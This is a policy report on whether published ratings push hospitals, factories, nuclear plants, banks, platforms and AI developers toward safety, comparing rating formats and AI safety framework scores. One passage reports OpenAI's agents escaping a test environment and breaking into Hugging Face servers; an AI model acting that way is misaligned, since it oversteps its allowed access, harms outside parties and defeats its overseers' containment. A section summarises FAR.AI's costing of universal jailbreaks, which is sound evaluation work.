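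However, the new employee Brewer had won was hired to meet the demand for data, which does not by itself make any patient safer. Other quality managers had told their boards that they could not guarantee accurate reports to the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Pham said that mentioning this agency usually worked best, because it controlled payments to the hospital. A regulator that could not withhold money or impose penalties would give staff a weaker argument.

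Larger surveys also suggest that publication gets the attention of senior managers. Laschober, Maxfield and Miranda (2005) surveyed 560 hospitals by telephone, and their early results indicated that public reporting had made quality programmes more visible. Hospitals seemed to be reacting to the reports rather than to complaints from patients or doctors who had read them. In *Hospital Response to Public Reporting of Quality Indicators*, Laschober, Maxfield and colleagues (2007) report that executives later said the reports had led their hospitals to invest more in improvement projects and better documentation.

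In a further survey, *Attitudes of hospital leaders toward publicly reported measures of health care quality*, 87% of hospitals said they had put published measures into their annual goals, and 90% said they regularly reviewed the results with their boards. But senior quality officers were less likely than chief executives and chief medical officers to agree that public reporting stimulates improvement. This is a problem for the argument, because quality officers are the people whom publication should help most, and they probably know best what hospitals do after their boards review the results. All these surveys rely on what hospitals say about themselves.

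### When colleagues resist

A chief executive's approval is not always enough. Katherine Kellogg, a researcher at MIT, observed American hospitals after July 2003, when the body that accredits medical training limited trainee doctors to 80 hours of work a week. This limit was binding, unlike a report, and surgical trainees had been working 100 to 120 hours.

*Operating Room* (Kellogg, 2009) compares two similar teaching hospitals, under the invented names Advent and Bayshore. Top managers at both had set up similar programmes to help trainees go home earlier. To use the programmes, trainees had to stand up to their supervising surgeons, many of whom wanted to keep the old hours. After 15 months of observation, daily practice had changed at Advent but not at Bayshore.

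Kellogg traces the difference to places at Advent where reformers could meet without the defenders of the old system. There, trainees of different ranks and sympathetic senior surgeons could agree on who would take over which tasks, and gain confidence that the others would support them. Bayshore's reformers never formed such an alliance. Many other hospitals failed too. In the first year, first-year trainees kept within the limit in only 33% of general surgery programmes.

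At a third hospital, Calhoun, the reformers did organise, and there were slightly more of them than at Advent, but they still lost. Kellogg (2012) describes in *Making the Cut* how surgeons who opposed the change associated the new practices with lower-status colleagues. The higher-status reformers feared for their standing and rejoined the opponents.

Kellogg's work supports the idea that outside pressure can give reformers arguments and allies. *Hot Lights and Cold Steel*, another of Kellogg's papers, adds that reformers need to feel they can fight their opponents without ruining their careers. But a binding rule with support from top management failed at two out of three hospitals, so a report with no legal force could easily fail as well.

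The comparison with surgical trainees may be too pessimistic for some safety measures. The trainees had to win the same argument every evening with the people who controlled their training, whereas a chief executive can postpone a launch or pay for an outside test with one decision. A report should therefore help safety staff more when they want a decision of this kind than when they want hundreds of engineers to change how they work.

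### Safety staff at AI companies

The most direct claims that published grades help safety staff at AI companies come from the publisher of the grades. When the Future of Life Institute released its first AI Safety Index in December 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum that one aim was to help safety researchers at the companies. Tegmark argued that colleagues see these researchers as a nuisance when a company is under no outside pressure, and that the researchers gain resources and influence once the company's reputation depends on them.

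In July 2026 Tegmark said that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Tegmark also pointed out that more than half of the companies (five of the nine) had answered the latest survey, whereas at first they had shown little interest. This shows that someone at those companies thought the survey worth answering, but not that it helped a safety researcher win an argument. Tegmark has an interest in the index appearing to work, and no employee of a graded company seems to have publicly confirmed the effect.

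A bad grade could also make life harder for safety staff. The head of safety may have written the document that the assessors criticise, and a chief executive can replace that person more easily than fix the underlying problem. Pham warned of a similar problem in hospitals, where quality managers suffered most when computer systems could not produce the data that reporting programmes required.

Answering assessors may also take staff time away from safety work. Brewer estimated that staff had to repeat 75% of the work for each programme because the programmes asked for similar but not identical data. According to Credentialing Resource Center's summary, hospitals in Pham's study moved resources away from conditions that no programme covered. At an AI company, the people who can explain a dangerous-capability test to an assessor may be the same people who run it, so filling in questionnaires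 would leave them less time for testing.

The most serious danger is that a company will punish employees for dealing with outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

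In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that work.

Korbak says OpenAI gave only one reason for the dismissal, how Korbak had communicated with METR, and provided no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denies.

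OpenAI has also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, without explaining how. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is some evidence about OpenAI's reputation, but it does not establish what happened.

The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. An employee who believes this will be reluctant to tell an assessor that a test is weak, or even to bring a critical report to a manager. METR was an invited investigator, but a regulator comparing companies would need to talk to many of the same people. The regulator could reduce the risk to them by agreeing with each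 company in writing, before the assessment starts, which employees will answer questions and what they may disclose.

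## Regulators that have published ratings of factories, nuclear plants, banks and online platforms

Outside health care, regulators have published judgements of named factories, nuclear plants, banks and online platforms. Most of these regulators could also punish companies, so a company that improved after a bad rating may have feared punishment more than publicity. Indonesia's environmental agency had the least power, so its factory ratings are the best test of the effect of publicity alone.

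### Colour ratings for Indonesian factories

In the 1980s and 1990s Indonesia's industrial output often grew by more than 10% a year, and factories caused between a quarter and a half of the pollution in Java's rivers. The government had little control over the factories. Its first serious attempt to change this, in 1989, relied on secret agreements between factories and provincial vice-governors, which had no legal force. In the *Introduction* to a book about the government's next attempt, Afsah, Blackman and colleagues report that one official, Nabiel Makarim, told them industry had little respect for the environment ministry's regulations and always had better lawyers.

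In June 1995 Indonesia's environmental agency, BAPEDAL, launched the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating (PROPER). It selected plants that put the most waste into rivers and gave each a colour rating. Black plants made virtually no effort to control pollution, and red plants made some effort but failed to meet the legal standards. Blue plants met the standards. Green plants polluted significantly less than the law allowed and also maintained their equipment well. Gold was for plants that matched international standards of excellence, and none earned it in the first three years.

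García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004) report in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* that BAPEDAL's staff had considered simpler designs. The staff expected the public to misread raw figures. They also thought a plain pass or fail would be unfair to plants that narrowly missed the standards and to those that did far better than the law required.

BAPEDAL told the first 187 plants their colour ratings privately in June and said it would publish them in December. Managers of red and black plants had six months to improve before their neighbours and customers saw the rating. Many had doubted the agency could carry out such a scheme. Afsah and colleagues write that some managers, after seeing their private ratings, said the regulator seemed to know more about their plants than the engineers did.

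Compliance rose quickly under PROPER, according to Development Asia's case study *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*. It might have risen anyway, so García López and colleagues compared the rated plants with a control group outside the scheme. They estimate that PROPER cut organic and chemical pollution in the plants' waste water by about 32%. The plants with the worst records responded most, cutting pollution at once and continuing to cut it over the following months.

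This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison of pollution, but it has weaknesses. BAPEDAL had deliberately chosen large polluters, which may have had more cheap improvements available than the plants in the control group. The data came from the plants' own reports and measured the concentration of pollutants, which a plant can lower by diluting its waste as well as by cleaning it.

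Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004) surveyed rated plants for *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* and concluded that PROPER worked largely by giving managers better information about their own plants, so publicity may not have been the main reason managers acted. Each plant received a one-page checklist of its environmental performance along with its colour rating, and managers said the checklist had made them aware of shortcomings.

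Wisconsin hospitals that received private reports did far less than those in the public report, which suggests that information alone would not have achieved as much. Indonesian managers also knew when they read their private ratings that the agency would publish them in December, so they had good reason to study the checklist. The survey therefore explains how managers knew what to fix, but cannot show that they would have fixed it without the deadline.

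In another study of the scheme, García, Afsah and Sterner found that foreign-owned plants were consistently more likely to respond than private Indonesian ones. This may be because the foreign parent companies had reputations to protect in other countries.

PROPER cost only about $350 per company per year. It had grown to 324 plants by June 1998 but collapsed that year during the Asian financial crisis. The government later revived it, and 3,694 companies took part in 2023, according to Hadi, Prabawani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of PROPER (business performance rating on environmental management) in Indonesia*. They list access to finance among the benefits of a gold rating, a reward the original scheme did not offer.

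### Scores and a watch list for American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had far more power over the plants it rated. It could fine them, order them to shut down, and refuse to let a closed plant restart.

The agency was already grading plants before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a reactor partly melted down. The lowest grade was a C, which still meant acceptable performance. *Reactor Oversight Process*, by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that Three Mile Island had received Bs.

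After the accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 12 to 24 months, a board of senior officials reviewed inspection reports and other evidence about each plant. By the mid-1990s, the board was scoring plants in four areas: operations, maintenance, engineering and "plant support", which ranged from radiation protection to housekeeping. A score of 1 meant superior performance, 2 good and 3 acceptable.

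The NRC inspected plants more often in areas where they scored 3, even though a 3 did not mean a plant was breaking the law. It reduced inspections at plants that scored 1 in every area. In the 1995 fiscal year it issued 44 reports. Seven sites scored 1 in every area, and six received at least one 3.

*Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Taylor, 1996) reports that when the NRC invited comments on the scheme, twenty-one companies and their trade association replied, but no state government, campaign group or member of the public did. Hardly anyone from the public attended the meetings where officials presented the scores.

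But people outside the NRC did use the scores. Companies complained that lenders, investors, state regulators and journalists read 1, 2 and 3 as good, fair and fail. One company called the scores "punitive particularly from an economic perspective". Another said that Wall Street attached meaning even to the length of time between a plant's assessments. For more than seven years, companies had been asking the NRC to drop the scores, and each time the agency had decided that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The companies may have exaggerated the damage, but they probably would not have campaigned for so long against scores that nobody used.

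They also said the scores gave officials influence over matters that no rule covered. Southern Nuclear Operating Company wrote that the NRC's staff had used SALP to press for more than the regulations required. Southern California Edison thought that officials could influence a plant's employees about as much as the plant's own managers could, although it admitted that officials and managers usually wanted the same things.

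A 1994 report by the consulting firm Towers Perrin made a broader version of this complaint. The industry's trade association had commissioned the firm to survey executives at all 44 companies licensed to operate nuclear plants. NRC's *Briefing by Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) on Their Nuclear Regulatory Review Study* (1994) records the association's president, Phillip Bayne, telling the agency that the industry generally had no problem with the formal rules, but that inconsistent and unclear criteria allowed officials to push companies beyond them.

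The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, objected that the report presented executives' opinions as facts. Leonard Wass, the Towers Perrin consultant who presented the results, conceded that they reflected only the industry's view. The executives' complaints are still useful evidence that a published score can make companies do things the law does not require. A non-binding report relies on this effect, although it becomes a problem when the official is wrong.

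From 1986 the NRC's senior managers met twice a year to discuss plants in decline, and they put the worst on a separate "watch list". Some of these plants could keep operating under closer supervision, while others had already shut down and needed NRC permission to restart. A listed plant could expect more inspections and a good deal of public attention.

The watch list did not reliably lead to quick repairs. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that 41 plants, 37% of the country's total, had been on it at some point in 11 years. Twenty-four had stayed on it for at least two years, including the two at Dresden in Illinois, which had been on it for seven. Other plants recovered. Callan's *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (1997) shows that two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida appeared on the watch list five times and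 on a list of superior performers once.

The NRC was also slow to list plants. Its managers discussed the Salem plant in New Jersey for three to four years before adding it, and by then its owner had already shut it down for safety reasons. The NRC required the owner to correct 43 deficiencies before restarting Salem, and 38 of them had existed while the plant was running.

The NRC's *Briefing on Analysis of Quantifying Plant Watch List Indicators* (1997) explains some of these delays. The agency had hired Arthur Andersen to review how it chose plants for the list. The consultants examined records from 1992 to 1996, interviewed more than 30 people, and modelled the performance of 109 plants. They concluded that the listed plants belonged there, but the NRC had sometimes acted late and had treated similar plants differently. GAO reports that they identified ten unlisted plants whose safety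 indicators resembled those of listed ones.

The consultants called the decisions highly subjective. Senior managers gave little weight to the safety indicators and a lot to new executives, reorganisations and improvement plans, whose value was hard to judge in advance. They also tended to wait until something went wrong before listing a plant. One commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, described a plant that had looked bad on the indicators for a decade but stayed off the list because it had not had a serious incident. An assessor of AI companies could make the same mistakes, by giving a company credit for a newly announced safety team or by overlooking a weak company because it has not yet had a serious incident.

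According to *Suspension of the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance Program* (Callan, 1998), the NRC suspended SALP in September 1998 after criticism in the Senate and at a meeting with industry and other interested groups. The NRC's review team had found that neither the public nor the industry properly understood the scores and watch-list decisions. In March 2000 the NRC formally ended SALP and extended a new system to almost all plants (NRC, 2000).

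Under the new system, officials give each inspection finding a colour according to how much it adds to the risk of an accident, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. The NRC decides how closely to supervise a plant based on the number and colour of its findings and on its performance indicators. This made the agency's decisions more predictable, but warnings still came late. In 2002 workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) concluded that the NRC was still slow to detect early signs of decline, particularly in how seriously a plant's staff and managers took safety.

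### The industry's confidential grades

American nuclear companies also rate one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, because they realised that another accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other nuclear companies, spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and writing up the results. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

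INPO did not publish the grades. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies that ran nuclear plants and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. Other executives sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling plant. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the sites with the top grade, an honour that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

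The pressure came from about two dozen people who understood the business and whose own companies would suffer if a colleague's plant had an accident. At least one company told the NRC that INPO's reports were better than the agency's, and recommended that the NRC adopt their format of criteria, comments and assessment for SALP. The same arrangement could work among AI developers. Only twelve have published a frontier safety framework, so their chief executives could easily meet as a group.

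INPO's grades had financial consequences as well as causing embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged lower premiums for sites with better grades. INPO also told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) used this connection at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where from 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but found the company's response unsatisfactory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to close in 1987. When the company submitted a plan to reopen, INPO convened an industry panel that condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The closure and the panel's verdict achieved more than years of confidential criticism had.

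American reactors became safer over these decades. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer and workers' exposure to radiation fell. But every plant had both INPO's grades and the NRC's public oversight, so no group of plants shows what either achieved without the other.

### The Bank of England's assessments of major banks

The Bank of England's reports on how prepared major banks are to fail safely are the closest match to a report on AI companies' safety documents, because in both cases officials judge a company's own account of how it would handle a disaster.

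During the 2008 financial crisis, the British government rescued several banks because their collapse would have cut people off from their money. The Bank of England can now take control of a failing bank, impose losses on its investors, and keep its branches and payment systems running. This works only if the bank has prepared, for example by making sure that it can value its assets quickly and that its contracts with suppliers will not end when it fails.

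When the scheme began, its rules covered banks with at least £50 billion in retail deposits. Each had to assess its own preparations, send the Bank a report and publish a summary. The Bank then published its own judgement on whether each bank would have enough money, be able to continue its business and coordinate with the authorities. The Bank describes more serious problems as "shortcomings" and lesser ones as "areas for further enhancement", but does not give an overall pass or fail.

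The first round, in June 2022, covered eight banks. The Bank concluded that a major British bank could fail safely, but found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. In the second round, in August 2024, it reported that the banks had made further progress but still had work to do. Managers can see from these written findings what to fix, and newspapers would find it harder to turn them into a league table than scores.

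The Bank of England has considerable legal power to back these judgements. Under the Banking Act 2009 it can order a bank to remove an obstacle to its safe failure, even if this means reorganising the business, and banks knew that a published shortcoming could lead to such an order. It also tells large banks how much loss-absorbing debt they must have. Banks had been preparing for years before the first public assessment, because the Bank had set a deadline of January 2022 for them to be ready.

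The improvements between 2022 and 2024 are weak evidence that publicity changed the banks' behaviour, because the same officials who identified the problems also judged whether the banks had fixed them, and nobody can fully test the preparations until a large bank fails.

### Australia's reports on online platforms

The Australian government has published "basic online safety expectations", which include taking reasonable steps to prevent harmful material. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, cannot fine a company for failing to meet them, but can order it to answer detailed questions about what it does. A company that fails to answer properly can face a fine.

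The first report, in December 2022, compared the answers of Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and the video-chat site Omegle on child sexual abuse. For example, Snap took an average of four minutes to respond to a user's report of abuse, while Microsoft took two days. Apple was not trying to detect known abuse images stored in iCloud. The report gave no scores, so it resembles a disclosure rule, but the commissioner publicly criticised the companies by name.

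The next report, in October 2023, covered Google, TikTok, Twitch, Discord and X, formerly Twitter. The commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer some questions properly and gave Google a formal warning. X challenged the decision in the Federal Court and lost. In February 2025 the commissioner fined the messaging service Telegram A$957,780 for answering questions about five months late.

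The effect on children's safety is less clear. When the commissioner compared large platforms again in August 2025, she reported some improvements but said that companies had taken few steps since the first questions three years earlier. Her criticism is credible because regulators have an incentive to claim success for their own schemes. The improvements may not be due to the reports. From December 2024, binding standards required many services to detect and remove known abuse material, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, and companies could anticipate these standards before they took effect.

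### How much the threat of enforcement explains

The threat of enforcement probably explains least in Indonesia. García and colleagues state that PROPER had no penalties or rewards except those that came from publicity, and factories had ignored the ministry's regulations for years. The threat may still have had some effect, because a red or black rating was an official statement that a plant was not meeting legal standards, and García López and colleagues point out that collecting such information signals that the authorities are becoming more serious.

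The 32% fall in pollution is therefore the best of these figures for judging what a rating can do with little power behind it. A report on AI companies would probably have a smaller effect, because BAPEDAL rated plants on what they discharged, and an assessor of safety documents has nothing so direct to measure.

For nuclear plants, the threat of a forced shutdown was severe but remote, since the NRC had ordered a running plant to close only once. Its fines in fiscal year 1996 totalled $3.7 million, about the cost of keeping one plant idle for two weeks. In 1993, workers at Millstone, in Connecticut, tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix a steam leak without stopping the reactor. NRC inspectors knew this and did not intervene. The NRC eventually imposed a fine of $237,500, less than the cost of shutting the plant for one day.

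At the three troubled plants that GAO studied, the NRC forced the owners to correct long-standing problems only after the plants had closed and needed its permission to restart. Powers that a regulator seldom uses may therefore add little to the effect of a bad rating. The scores did worry investors, partly because a badly run plant was more likely to have an expensive shutdown.

Enforcement probably explains most of the British banks' improvement, since they had a deadline and a regulator that could give them orders. In Australia, enforcement explains why companies answered, and perhaps some of the later changes in their behaviour. Attaching fines to the answers did not quickly improve safety, but it did give the commissioner facts that companies had never published. A regulator of AI companies could use a similar power to learn which tests a company has actually run.

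Publicity and enforcement can also strengthen each other. García López and colleagues cite research on 15 pulp and paper companies in British Columbia, where a government list of polluters strengthened the effect of ordinary fines. The press releases that Johnson studied, which announced fines, may have worked in the same way.

| | What the assessors judged | Who they named | Power behind the rating | What changed | Credit due to publication |
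|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPER, Indonesia | Water pollution and efforts to control it | 187 factories at first, later 324 | Legal limits, weakly enforced | Pollution fell by about 32% against a control group | Probably substantial, but managers also learned about their own plants |
| SALP and the watch list, United States | Plant performance, from inspections and other evidence | Every nuclear plant; the worst on the watch list | Inspections, fines and closure | Investors and state officials used the scores; some listed plants stayed poor for years | Some influence on managers; effect on safety unclear |
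| INPO, United States | Plant operations and safety culture | Every nuclear site, but only to fellow chief executives and a few others | Insurance premiums and reports to the NRC | Safety improved across the industry | None, since the grades were confidential; peer pressure probably helped |
| Bank of England | Banks' own reports on their preparations to fail safely | Eight major banks in 2022 | Orders to remove obstacles | The Bank reported progress between 2022 and 2024 | Probably small, and hard to separate from the Bank's legal powers |
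| eSafety, Australia | Companies' answers about child safety | Large online platforms | Fines for not answering, and later binding safety standards | New facts became public; safety improved slowly | Modest at best for safety |

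## How the method of comparison changes what companies do

A regulator that has scored several companies can publish the results as a ranking, letter grades, passes and fails, or a written review without scores. The format affects what companies do, because outsiders may see an improvement in one format but not in another.

### Four companies in four formats

Suppose a regulator scores four invented AI developers out of 100. Alder gets 71, Birch 48, Cedar 46 and Dogwood 17. If the regulator uses letter grades, an A starts at 80, a B at 60, a C at 40 and a D at 20, and anything lower is an F. If it grades pass or fail instead, the pass mark is 50.

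| | Ranking | Letter grade | Pass mark | Written review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (71) | 1st, cannot rise | B, 9 points short of an A | Pass | No outsider checks its tests |
| Birch (48) | 2nd, needs 24 points to overtake Alder | C, 12 points short of a B | Fail by 2 points | Does not state which test result would stop a release |
| Cedar (46) | 3rd, needs 3 points to overtake Birch | C, 14 points short of a B | Fail by 4 points | Stops testing a model once it is on sale |
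| Dogwood (17) | 4th, needs 30 points to overtake Cedar | F, 3 points short of a D | Fail by 33 points | Protects its model weights poorly |

Each company can buy an extra set of tests that costs $2 million and adds three points to its score. Customers and recruits see only the published result, and moving up a place, a grade or from fail to pass is worth $5 million to a company. With a ranking, Cedar would gain $3 million overall, because the tests would raise its score to 49, one point above Birch's. With letter grades, Dogwood would gain the same amount by reaching a D, and with a pass mark, Birch would gain it by reaching 51. In each case, the other three companies would spend $2 million without changing their published result. Alder has no reason to buy the tests in any of these formats.

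A ranking can also reward a company for being the least bad. Alder could lose 22 points and still come first, and if all four scores halved, the order would stay the same. A company can even rise because another has declined. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so xAI's fall accounted for one of the two places Meta gained. But rankings can also start useful competition. If Cedar buys the tests, Birch will drop to third unless it buys them too. If both buy them, both will be safer, but Cedar will have paid $2 million to keep the same rank. If Cedar expects this, it may not buy them. Companies competing for places also have less reason to share safety methods.

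Letter grades concentrate effort near the boundaries. Dogwood has a strong reason to gain the three points that would raise its grade to a D, but almost none to gain the next ten, which would not raise it further. Alder can lose 11 points and keep its B. Adding pluses and minuses would put more companies close to a boundary, but would require assessors to make finer distinctions than their evidence may support.

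A pass mark has little effect on companies far from it. Dogwood may decide that 33 points are out of reach, and Alder has already passed. This was one reason Indonesia's environmental agency chose five colours over a simple pass or fail. A pass mark is still useful to a buyer who needs a simple rule, such as a ministry that signs contracts only with companies that pass.

The written review is the only one of the four formats that gives Alder something to gain, because it describes a weakness at Alder too. A company doesn't have to reach a threshold to get credit, so the one whose weakness is cheapest to fix gains most. In the example this is probably Birch, which could start by writing down a rule for stopping a release. The drawback is that people have to read the review. METR's survey of twelve companies' policies has no scores, so a busy investor would struggle to tell which company is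 weakest. If there is only a one-in-three chance that anyone notices an improvement worth $5 million, its expected value is about $1.7 million, which is less than the tests cost.

### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, combined several of these formats in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It gave each company an overall percentage and, for each of 65 criteria, a score with reasons and a suggestion for improvement. Its researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

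- risk identification, or which dangers the company looks for
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk
- risk treatment, or which safeguards it uses and how it checks that they still work
- risk governance, or who makes the decisions and who can challenge them

For each criterion, a framework can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One criterion is how often the company promises to test its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it set both a fixed interval and an amount of additional computing that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean internet company,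 scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
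| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

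These scores are for documents that some companies have since replaced. Anthropic's, for example, is for the version of May 2025.

With a pass mark of 50%, all twelve companies would have failed, and the highest-scoring company would have been 16 points short. With a pass mark of 20%, five would have passed, and Microsoft and Amazon, each two points short, would have had the strongest reason to improve.

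### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice among the companies on every criterion. SaferAI calculated it by combining the highest score on each criterion using the usual weights. The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

A company could improve its governance score by copying its competitors' practices. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for having a committee of managers dedicated to AI risk, while nine companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for its safety policy, and no other company scored above 25%. Anthropic also had the highest overall score, but it scored only 10% on the criterion for an internal safety advisory group, where OpenAI scored 90%.

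This gives safety staff a strong argument. If an employee proposes a risk committee because airlines or banks have one, a manager can reply that AI is different. That reply doesn't work when the example is an AI developer that competes for the same customers and engineers, has made the same promise and is still in business. The employee can also show the manager the competitor's wording, which is easier to approve than a general request to improve governance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) used the same approach when it advised Google DeepMind to publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard".

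The argument has some weak points. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so its scores show that a competitor has promised something, and a manager may ask for evidence that the competitor does it. SaferAI found that 16 of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the five it considered leaders in model capabilities. These companies may have good ideas to copy, or they may find it easy to make ambitious promises because few people press them to follow through. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall and had the highest score on several governance criteria.

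The 54% figure is probably a little high as well. If assessors sometimes score too generously and sometimes too harshly, taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion will pick up more of the generous mistakes. No company has adopted all the best practices together, so nobody knows what the whole set would cost.

The peer ceiling is more useful in governance than in risk analysis and evaluation. In governance it is 75%, against a median of 20%, and companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from older industries. In risk analysis and evaluation it is only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that some of the methods needed may not exist yet. If so, companies need research more than they need a better competitor to copy.

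### A minimum standard for models

FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, applied the same idea to the models themselves. In July 2026 it published a leaderboard of four models' safeguards and a minimum standard for safeguards. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that other developers already use, so a developer whose model falls short cannot reasonably claim that the defences are impossible to build.

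The leaderboard measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers tried 1,500 combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques on each model, 1,000 of them random and 500 chosen with expert help. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,200.

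A measure in dollars shows improvements that a ranking or pass mark would hide. If Google raised the cost of breaking its model from $278 to $5,000, the model would still rank third of four, but customers could see that it had become much harder to attack.

FAR.AI lists the least secure model first because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another. The weakest widely available model therefore matters most for misuse, and a minimum standard puts pressure on the company that sells it. A minimum standard is less suited to other dangers. If the main worry is that a developer will lose control of an unusually capable model, the companies that most need to improve may have met the standard long ago.

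As FAR.AI stresses, meeting the standard does not show that a model is secure, because it tested only a selection of attacks. But unlike with SaferAI's scores, a developer cannot improve its results on these tests just by promising stronger safeguards.

### Weights and disagreements between assessors

A regulator's choice of weights determines which improvements earn companies the most credit. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scorecard whose headings match SaferAI's, covering the risks already known from research is worth 5% of the overall score. It counts for half of a category that makes up 40% of risk identification, which is itself a quarter of the total. Having outside testers with the expertise to look for unknown risks is worth only about 0.5%. A company that wants a better score will naturally start with the known risks, even if the unknown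 ones are more dangerous.

Weights can also decide which company ranks first. SaferAI gave each of its four dimensions 25%, and Anthropic beat OpenAI by a point. If governance had counted for 15% and the other three dimensions had shared the rest equally, OpenAI would have won by 33% to 32%. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, so a regulator should publish its weights with its reasons and check whether reasonable alternatives would change the result.

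A single judgement can matter just as much. On a criterion worth 5% of the total, raising a score from 25% ("partially addressed") to 50% ("moderately addressed") adds 1.25 points, which could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI acknowledges that the line between those two levels is not always sharp.

One SaferAI researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show whether a separate team would have reached the same ones. A regulator could test this by having two assessors score every document independently and publishing how often they differed. SaferAI did publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the exact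 sentence it disputes.

Assessors can also disagree because they measure different things. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch assessed safety practices in general, while SaferAI assessed only the commitments in companies' frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's 2024 assessment but had fallen behind by July 2025. Google DeepMind replied that the new report left out some of its safety work. This objection had some merit, since SaferAI's first assessment covered all of a company's public documents, not just its framework. Some of Meta's apparent progress may therefore have come from the change of method.

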